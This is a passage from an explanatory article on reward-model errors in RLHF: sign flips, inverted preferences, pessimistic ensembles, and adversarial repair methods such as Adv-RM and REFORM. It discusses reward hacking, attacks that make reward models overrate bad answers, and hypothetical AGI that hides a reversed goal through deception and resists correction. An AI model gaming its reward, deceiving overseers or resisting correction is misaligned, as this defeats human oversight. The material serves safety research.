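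To produce a score, a reward model multiplies a list of numbers h, which summarizes the prompt and answer at the last token, by a list of weights w. The score can be written as

‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos α,

where α is the angle between the two lists. Smaller angles give higher scores, and angles above 90° give negative ones.

In the original Llama-based model, the average angle was 77.9° for sound answers and 92.8° for harmful ones. Training on politeness shrank this difference from 14.9° to 1.2°, but sound answers still had the smaller average angle. Training on harmful preferences also narrowed the difference, then reversed it, so that the average angle was smaller for harmful answers by 1.0° to 1.4°. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the difference had already shrunk by about 70%, but the harmful answer scored higher in only 3 to 8% of pairs.

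Even harmless fine-tuning on a narrow subject can therefore remove most of the separation between sound and harmful advice. The control wasn't entirely neutral, though, because its polite answers were often less specific as well. Puri and Prakash suggest that this may explain the 9.5%, since their harmful answers also tended to be reassuring. They did not test whether the angles have to shrink before preferences can flip. Most of their results come from single runs, and both reward models came from the same developer.

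They also trained the underlying language models on the same 1,000 comparisons and concluded that reward models are easier to invert. After DPO, the Llama model gave the harmful answer a higher probability per token in 67 to 71% of pairs, up from 25%. The Qwen model's rate rose only from 22.5% to about 30%. These percentages are based on probabilities rather than scores, so they aren't directly comparable with those for the reward models. Despite these increases, an AI judge found no misaligned answers among 800 that the DPO-trained models wrote to the open-ended questions.

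### Could a sign error be catastrophic?

The GPT-2 bug did no lasting damage. Some people who study AI risk have asked what a similar error might do in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities at least as broad as a person's.

The worry is that a system could end up seeking whatever people consider worst. It assumes that developers give the system an accurate description of what people value, that an error reverses the goal but leaves everything else working, that nobody notices in time, and that the system is capable enough to pursue the reversed goal despite opposition.

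Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, uses "hyperexistential" for outcomes worse than everyone dying quickly. He argues that developers should keep an AGI's design far from any design that could lead to such an outcome. A system that maximizes an exact description of human values is too close, because changing a single sign would make it minimize that description. Anyone trying to extort the system could also use the description to find the most effective threat.

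The website Reducing Suffering makes a broader argument about "near misses", in which developers get a system's values almost right. Some near misses could cause astronomical amounts of suffering. In those cases, promoting your values more successfully can make the future worse by those same values.

#### Would anyone notice?

A common reply is that developers would notice the problem early, because a system trained on a reversed goal would behave badly while it was still weak, and they would switch it off. Usually such a system fails to learn anything useful. To hide the error, it would need to be skilled at deception, which also takes time to learn.

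Critics answer that the GPT-2 run finished before any of the researchers noticed the sign error. Computing hardware is expensive, so developers have good reason to keep training overnight. Large companies with careful engineers and automated tests still have serious failures, often because of configuration errors and updates. An update could also introduce a sign error late in training or after release, when the system already has the skills to resist correction.

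The argument from early detection is strongest if a system learns its abilities and its goal together. Developers of language models usually train them to predict text first and apply a reward later, as they did with GPT-2, so many abilities are already present when a reversed reward takes effect. Behavior still changes over many updates, and anyone who reads the outputs can see the change. In the GPT-2 case, labelers probably did see it but had no way to stop the run, which is easier to fix than a failure nobody can detect.

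#### Would everything else have to be right?

Another reply is that a sign error leads to the worst outcome only if almost everything else is correct. If the system's description of human values is poor, reversing it would more likely produce something useless or a more ordinary disaster. Many sign errors would also affect other parts of a system. If an error reversed a bonus for exploring new strategies, for instance, the system might stop improving.

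The GPT-2 case counts partly against this reply, since the bug reversed the reward without making the text incoherent. But the reward model only had to recognize explicit text, which is far easier than describing everything people value. Christian and colleagues found that reward models agreed with people even less about the worst things than about the best, so those models don't meet the first assumption, though better ones would come closer.

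#### Guesses about the probability

In online discussions of the GPT-2 bug, one participant estimated a chance of under one in a million that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anyone noticed. Another started at roughly 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, and lowered the estimate to about 1 in 30,000 after reading the first participant's argument. These are personal guesses about different things, because the first estimate assumes that the sign error has occurred.

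They also disagreed about how to act on such small probabilities. The first participant thought acting on them was like giving in to a mugger who threatens an absurdly large harm with almost no chance of carrying it out. Others thought that even one in a million was too high for an outcome this bad, especially if precautions are easy to take.

### Goals that are safer to reverse

Some proposals accept that a sign error might happen and try to make it less harmful.

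#### The same score for everything very bad

Yudkowsky suggests that an early AGI should not contain a complete description of human values, especially the parts that identify outcomes worse than death. If labelers gave death and anything worse the same "bad" label, a reversed system would be less able to distinguish between them.

To show how this would work in a reward model, we can change the four-output example by moving one percentage point of reference probability from C to a new output E, which is fluent and cruel and has a true reward of −3.0. If the reward model scores E correctly and a bug flips the sign of only the score, E makes up 78% of the optimal policy's outputs at β = 0.5. With the same bug, if no score can fall below −1.0, E's share is 6%.

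When the signs are correct, the floor raises E's share of outputs from about 1 in 88,000 to 1 in 1,600, because the reward model now gives E the same score as gibberish. Whether the floor is worth using depends on how bad E is and how likely a sign error is.

#### A harmless decoy

Developers could also add a decoy by making something harmless the worst possible outcome, such as a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code on it. A reversed system would then fill the world with such paper. Yudkowsky rejects this idea. A capable system would realize that no one would make the paper if the system's own goal didn't forbid it, so it would have a reason to leave the decoy out when designing its successor. He also considers a decoy that would occasionally occur anyway, but its weight has to be small enough that the system doesn't devote all its effort to preventing it.

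A decoy also fails if the error reverses only the part of the goal that describes human values. Decoys are also harder to use with language models, because a meaningless string is very improbable under the reference policy. If a decoy string had a reference probability of one in a billion, it would have to score below about −11 for the reversed optimal policy at β = 0.5 to assign it more probability than E. Even then, training would almost never sample the string, so the policy would probably reach E first.

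#### A goal with the same best outcome in both directions

Suppose a system maximizes X · U, where U measures how good an outcome is, from 0 to 1, and X is a trivial feature that the system can set to 1 or −1. The product is highest, at 1, when X = 1 and U = 1, and lowest, at −1, when X = −1 and U = 1. A system that minimizes the product by mistake therefore still aims for the best outcome and only sets X differently. In a language model, X could depend on whether an answer ends with a particular punctuation mark.

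Reversing the sign of either factor has the same effect as reversing the product, so the proposal protects against more errors than a decoy does. However, it doesn't protect against a reward model that has learned the wrong preferences. Suppose U is the sigmoid reward, σ(r − r_ref). If swapped labels negate every score, U becomes 1 − U. The product is then X · (1 − U), and both its highest and lowest values occur at the worst answers. The proposal could have protected the GPT-2 run from its sign error, but it would not help with a reward model inverted by training like Puri and Prakash's.

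## Low scores created on purpose, and repairs for false ones

Developers also lower scores deliberately in ordinary training, to keep the policy away from outputs that the reward model may have overrated. Gao and colleagues traced most overoptimization to outputs unlike those in the training comparisons, so one remedy, called pessimism, is to lower the reward wherever the reward model's scores are uncertain. Pessimism gives good but unfamiliar answers falsely low scores by design, on the assumption that falsely high scores do more harm.

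### The lowest score in an ensemble

One way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores r₁, …, r_k of an answer:

- the mean, (r₁ + … + r_k)/k;
- the minimum, min(r₁, …, r_k);
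- a variance penalty, mean − λ · variance.

With the minimum, an answer ends up overrated only if every member overrates it.

As in Gao's study, Coste and colleagues replaced human labelers with a larger "gold" model. They flipped 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. When they kept the best of up to 12,500 answers, overoptimization occurred with the mean but not with the minimum or the variance penalty. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than those from single reward models. Under PPO, the two pessimistic rules also needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered performance. They warned that the minimum can also lower performance because it is so conservative.

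Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula covers all three rules:

combined score = −β log[(exp(−r₁/β) + … + exp(−r_k/β))/k].

The formula describes an imaginary adversary who can give more weight to the low-scoring members, subject to a KL penalty. When β is large, the penalty prevents this reweighting and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, it gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the policy's KL penalty, though they say the two coefficients could differ.

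### One ensemble, two outcomes

Suppose three reward models score A, B and C correctly in the four-output example. Two of them give D, the gibberish, a false score of 3.0, and the third gives it the correct −1.0. In a second case, all three score B, C and D correctly, but A is written in an unfamiliar style and gets scores of 1.8, 1.6 and −0.4, which average to the correct 1.0. The table shows the optimal policy at β = 0.5.

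| Rule | D's score, case 1 | D's share | Average true reward | A's score, case 2 | A's share | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.67 | 11% | 0.38 | 1.00 | 34% | 0.56 |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 0.06% | 0.56 | −0.40 | 3.0% | 0.35 |
| Hahami's formula | −0.45 | 0.2% | 0.56 | 0.13 | 8.3% | 0.39 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | −1.89 | 0.01% | 0.56 | 0.01 | 6.6% | 0.38 |

Every pessimistic rule almost eliminates the gibberish in the first case, but in the second the same rules give a low score to the best answer, and B takes its place. The rules can detect that the members disagree, but not which member is right. The variance penalty gives D a lower score than any member did. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the members' scores could justify that score.

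If all three reward models gave D a score of 3.0, every rule would return 3.0, and 65% of the outputs would be gibberish, just as with a single reward model. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the members' scores alone can't reveal an error that all of them share. They also calculate how many independent reward models an ensemble is worth when it averages its scores:

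k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the members' errors. In one of their tests, four models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56.

Combining scores also requires a common zero point, which separately trained reward models don't have. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 5 points lower than the others', the minimum will usually be that model's score, and the ensemble adds nothing. Standardizing each model's scores over a whole dataset doesn't fix this, because the arbitrary constant in each model's scores can vary by prompt. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds the minimum into DPO. It takes the implicit rewards of several policies trained on different parts of the data, cancels the constants by subtracting each policy's average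 reward over other answers to the same prompt, and then takes the minimum.

### A worst case over reward functions

An ensemble requires several reward models in memory. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one. Their method, AdvPO, uses h, the reward model's internal summary of an answer, and the weights that turn it into a score. The uncertainty of a score is

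b · √(hᵀM⁻¹h),

where M summarizes the h lists in the preference data and b sets the size of the confidence region. If h records only whether an answer has some feature, and n answers in the data have it, the uncertainty is b/√(n + 1) in the simplest case. It is b/10 for a feature that appeared 99 times and b for one that never appeared, regardless of whether the feature is good or bad.

AdvPO finds the single set of weights in the confidence region that is worst for the policy as a whole, instead of subtracting this amount from each answer separately. Suppose a weight could be wrong by 0.5 in either direction, and the feature is +1 in one answer and −1 in another. Separate penalties would subtract 0.5 from each answer. But if the weight is too high, the first answer is overrated and the second is underrated by the same amount, so a policy that gives both equally often loses nothing under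 AdvPO. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than separate penalties.

To limit the pessimism further, they compare the policy with reference answers that are known to be acceptable. If g is the difference between the average h of the policy's answers and that of the reference answers, the policy maximizes

learned reward − learned reward of the reference answers − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g) − β · KL.

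The uncertainty penalty is zero for a policy whose answers have the same average features as the reference answers, but it applies in full to a policy that moves to an unfamiliar style, even if that style is better. In tests on dialogue and summarization, which included human judgments, AdvPO did better than standard PPO and earlier uncertainty penalties. The uncertainty formula assumes an infinitely wide network, so it is an approximation for real reward models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a similar worst-case objective to justify a different regularizer, also under the assumption that the reward is linear in fixed features.

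### How pessimism turns into imitation

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, drop the confidence region. Their adversary chooses the reward function r that minimizes

preference loss + η · (policy's average reward − average reward of baseline answers − β · KL).

The first term keeps r consistent with the comparisons. The second, with strength η, pushes the scores of the policy's answers as low as possible relative to those of the baseline answers, which can be the preferred answers in the dataset. The adversary can lower any score that the comparisons don't determine.

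In practice this becomes DPO with an extra term, and the derivation is short. Under certain conditions, the reward function can be chosen first and the policy second, so the policy is the optimal one for r. Its average reward minus the KL penalty then equals β log Z, with Z from the formula for the optimal policy. As in the derivation of DPO, every answer's reward is β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z, so β log Z cancels when we subtract the average reward of the baseline answers. Since π_ref is fixed, the only part that training can change is

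−ηβ · average of log π(baseline answer).

This is the supervised fine-tuning loss, which trains the policy to imitate the baseline answers. The preference loss becomes the DPO loss because r is now the policy's implicit reward. Liu and colleagues call the combination Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). With two 7-billion-parameter chat models, RPO did better than DPO on standard conversation tests.

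In a small example from the paper, there are three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first beats the second. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the second answer has zero probability, so a policy that splits evenly between the first and third answers minimizes it. If the true rewards of the three answers are 1, 0.5 and 0, in that order, this policy averages 0.5. Adding the imitation term moves all the probability to the first answer, which raises the average to 1.

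But suppose the third answer has a true reward of 2. The data would be the same, so RPO would still produce only the first answer and average 1, while the policy that splits its outputs between the first and third would average 1.5.

### Recent tests of pessimism

Afrin and Shihab compared ways of combining five AI judges' scores on school maths problems. A very small language model wrote 32 answers per problem, and at least one was correct for about 44 of the 120 test problems. Based on their published averages, selecting by the minimum score gave a correct answer for 13 problems, by the mean score for 12, and by the best single judge's score for 9. The differences between the ensemble rules could easily be due to chance. The benefit of adding judges was clearer. Averaged over all possible groups of judges, going from one to five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points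 (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The minimum's large advantage in the 2023 experiments therefore may not carry over to other settings, though this test covered only one task and a model that rarely solved it.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had more success with a different measure of uncertainty. They trained a small network on ordinary answers from a 3-billion-parameter language model to predict a reward model's internal features. Its predictions are worse on unusual answers, so they subtracted the prediction error from the reward model's score and chose the answer with the highest result out of 512. The table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were correct.

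| Test | Reward model only | Reward minus prediction error | Prediction error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three tests, although the small network had been trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. But on two of them, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked better. Part of the benefit may therefore come from replacing a poor reward model with a preference for typical answers, which works when typical answers tend to be right.

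Yu and colleagues criticize methods that keep the distribution of chosen answers close to the original policy, because these methods reject better answers that are slightly unfamiliar. Their own penalty doesn't measure quality either, so it could lower the score of a correct solution for using an unusual method. Accuracy measures only the penalty's net effect, not how many such solutions it rejected.

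Disagreement between reward models may be a poor guide to quality on ordinary answers. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, compared two reward models with a gold model. On the starting policy's own answers, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05, so a penalty for disagreement would lower the scores of good and bad answers almost equally. On answers from a policy trained to exploit the first reward model, the correlation was −0.70. This is partly because the training also rewarded that policy for answers that the second reward model scored low.

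### When the trade is worth making

The two ensemble cases give a rough estimate of when the minimum is better than the mean. At β = 0.5, switching from the mean to the minimum gains 0.18 of true reward in the first case and loses 0.21 in the second, so the minimum is worth using only if the first case is at least 1.2 times as common as the second. At β = 0.1, the switch gains 1.97 in the first case, where over 99% of outputs under the mean are gibberish, and loses 0.59 in the second. The minimum is then worth using even if the first case is only 0.3 times as common as the second. Pessimism is more valuable when the KL penalty is weak, and under a strong penalty the mean may be enough.

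Scoring a good output too low also hardly matters when the policy has an alternative that is nearly as good. But on a hard maths problem, every correct solution may differ from the reward model's training data, and a pessimistic reward could then favor a wrong one that resembles that data. Pessimism makes most sense where one bad output could do serious harm and ordinary answers are good enough, and less sense where developers want the policy to discover something new.

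Pessimism also makes the scores it lowers harder to correct, because the policy stops producing the answers that labelers would need to see. Developers could avoid this by training on the pessimistic score and sending the uncertain answers to labelers anyway. New labels would lower D's score in the first case and raise A's in the second. But choosing answers by uncertainty may not be efficient. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier study of language reward models in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

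### Repairing falsely high scores

Clipping and reward shaping limit the effect of a wrong score but leave the reward model unchanged. Adversarial training corrects the reward model by finding answers it scores wrongly and adding them to its training data.

Bukharin and colleagues developed a version called Adv-RM. They train an attacking policy with the reward

r₁ − λ · r₂, if r₁ is above the starting policy's average,

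where r₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and r₂ is the score from a second one. Answers that don't reach the average get a lower reward. With λ between 8 and 12, the attacker looks for answers that the first model likes and the second strongly dislikes.

The attacks worked on three leading public reward models. Human judges confirmed that the answer with the higher score was worse in 100% of pairs for a 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for a 70-billion one and 79% for a 340-billion one. The smallest model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the middle one to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to text without punctuation.

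To repair a reward model, the team added about 1,000 pairs to its training data and retrained it from scratch. Each pair ranked an ordinary answer above an adversarial one. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a standard one. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The process used 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse.

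Adv-RM is designed to find only falsely high scores, but it could create falsely low ones. Bukharin and colleagues assume that an unusual answer with a high score is bad, so the pairs they add need no human labels. For the 340-billion-parameter model, the judges did not confirm this assumption in 21% of pairs. Even when the label is right, the reward model may learn to penalize a superficial feature of the rejected answer, as happened in experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues with a similar number of pairs. For example, if many adversarial answers lack punctuation, a reward model could learn to give a good answer a lower score because it lacks punctuation too. Bukharin and colleagues did not test for this.

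### Repairing scores in both directions

The search by Pathmanathan and Huang, described earlier, finds good answers that score too low as well as bad answers that score too high. Their full method, REFORM, uses the results to retrain the reward model. They start with the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that these have the most influence. For each pair, the search produces a variant of the good answer and a variant of the bad one. If the good variant scores below the original bad answer, or the bad variant scores above the original good answer, they add a training pair that ranks the variant correctly.

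This enlarged the two training sets by about 10%. Accuracy on unmodified test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on the first dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the second. The reward model had to be retrained from scratch, because when the team only fine-tuned the existing one on the new pairs, accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, barely better than chance.

Pathmanathan and Huang edited the better answer in each pair and measured how often its score dropped below that of the worse one. This tests for falsely low scores, although they present it as a general test of robustness. On average across edits that added padding, repetition, misspellings or capital letters, the retrained models lost less accuracy than the originals, but they did slightly worse on capital letters alone.

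The retrained reward model also gave very low scores to fewer rejected answers. For DPO training, the team had the starting policy write two answers per prompt and used the reward model to decide which to reject. The original reward model gave some rejected answers extremely low scores. The researchers read these answers and found that many had superficial features that the reward model had wrongly learned to penalize, of which the paper gives four examples.

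| Answer | Original score | Score after REFORM |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what crack cocaine is | −19.6 | 6.1 |
| Advises a regulator who has been offered favors | −11.2 | 9.0 |
| Declines to help manipulate public records | −11.8 | 5.7 |
| Explains how to rob a gas station | −13.4 | −4.8 |

Two reward models don't share a zero point, so some of these increases could come from a shift of the whole scale. But the three acceptable answers rose by 17 to 26 points and the harmful one by only 9, so a uniform shift can't explain all of the increases. The examples were chosen by hand and don't show how common such errors are. DPO doesn't use the size of a low score, so correcting one changes the training data only if it changes which answer loses. Under PPO, a score of −19.6 could distort the update even if the ranking of the answers stayed the same.

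Whether REFORM's new labels are right depends on the standard used to judge responses. In one example, the search produced a refusal to help with a cyberattack, written with many misspellings and random capitals. It scored −1.2, while two fluent answers that explained how to carry out the attack scored 3.3 and 2.1. If the standard is harmlessness, the refusal's score is falsely low. A labeler who also cared about clear writing would have reason to mark it down, though probably not below the other two.

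Of the methods in this section, only REFORM searches for falsely low scores. The paraphrase term from *reWordBench* can raise them, but only near answers that already have accurate scores. Reversing Adv-RM's roles, so that the attacker looks for answers that the second reward model scores high and the first scores low, would produce candidates. Adv-RM doesn't need people to check its answers because an unusual answer with a high score is probably bad. But unusual answers with low scores are probably bad too, so people would have to check which candidates deserve higher scores.

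### What a direct test would need

A direct test for falsely low scores needs answers known to be good independently of the reward model. In maths and programming, exact checkers can do most of this checking, as long as people review the answers they reject. On open-ended questions, AI judges are a weak substitute for people. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They also proved that when a single judge is the standard, its random errors look like errors shared by all the reward models being tested. A second judge with errors independent of the first judge's would solve this, but such judges are hard to find.

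The answers should include kinds that current policies rarely write, such as unusual proofs, answers in dialect, and factual statements about the groups whose names scored low in the token studies. Each needs a bad counterpart with the same surface features, to check that the reward model still scores good answers above bad ones in that style.

Scores have no fixed zero, so the test also needs to compare answers to the same prompt. One natural measure is the number of answers that experts rate above the policy's usual output but the reward model scores below the policy's average. Training would make these answers less likely because their advantage has the wrong sign. Comparing the counts with and without an uncertainty penalty would measure how many more good answers fall below the average because of the penalty.

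If 1% of good answers have this problem, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one, and a larger sample can estimate the rate. A guided search like REFORM's can find much rarer errors but doesn't show how common they are. Finally, someone would have to train one policy on the original scores and another on corrected ones, then compare how often each produces the good answers. Without that step, the test couldn't distinguish errors that make the policy lose its best answers from those that Shang and colleagues found harmless.
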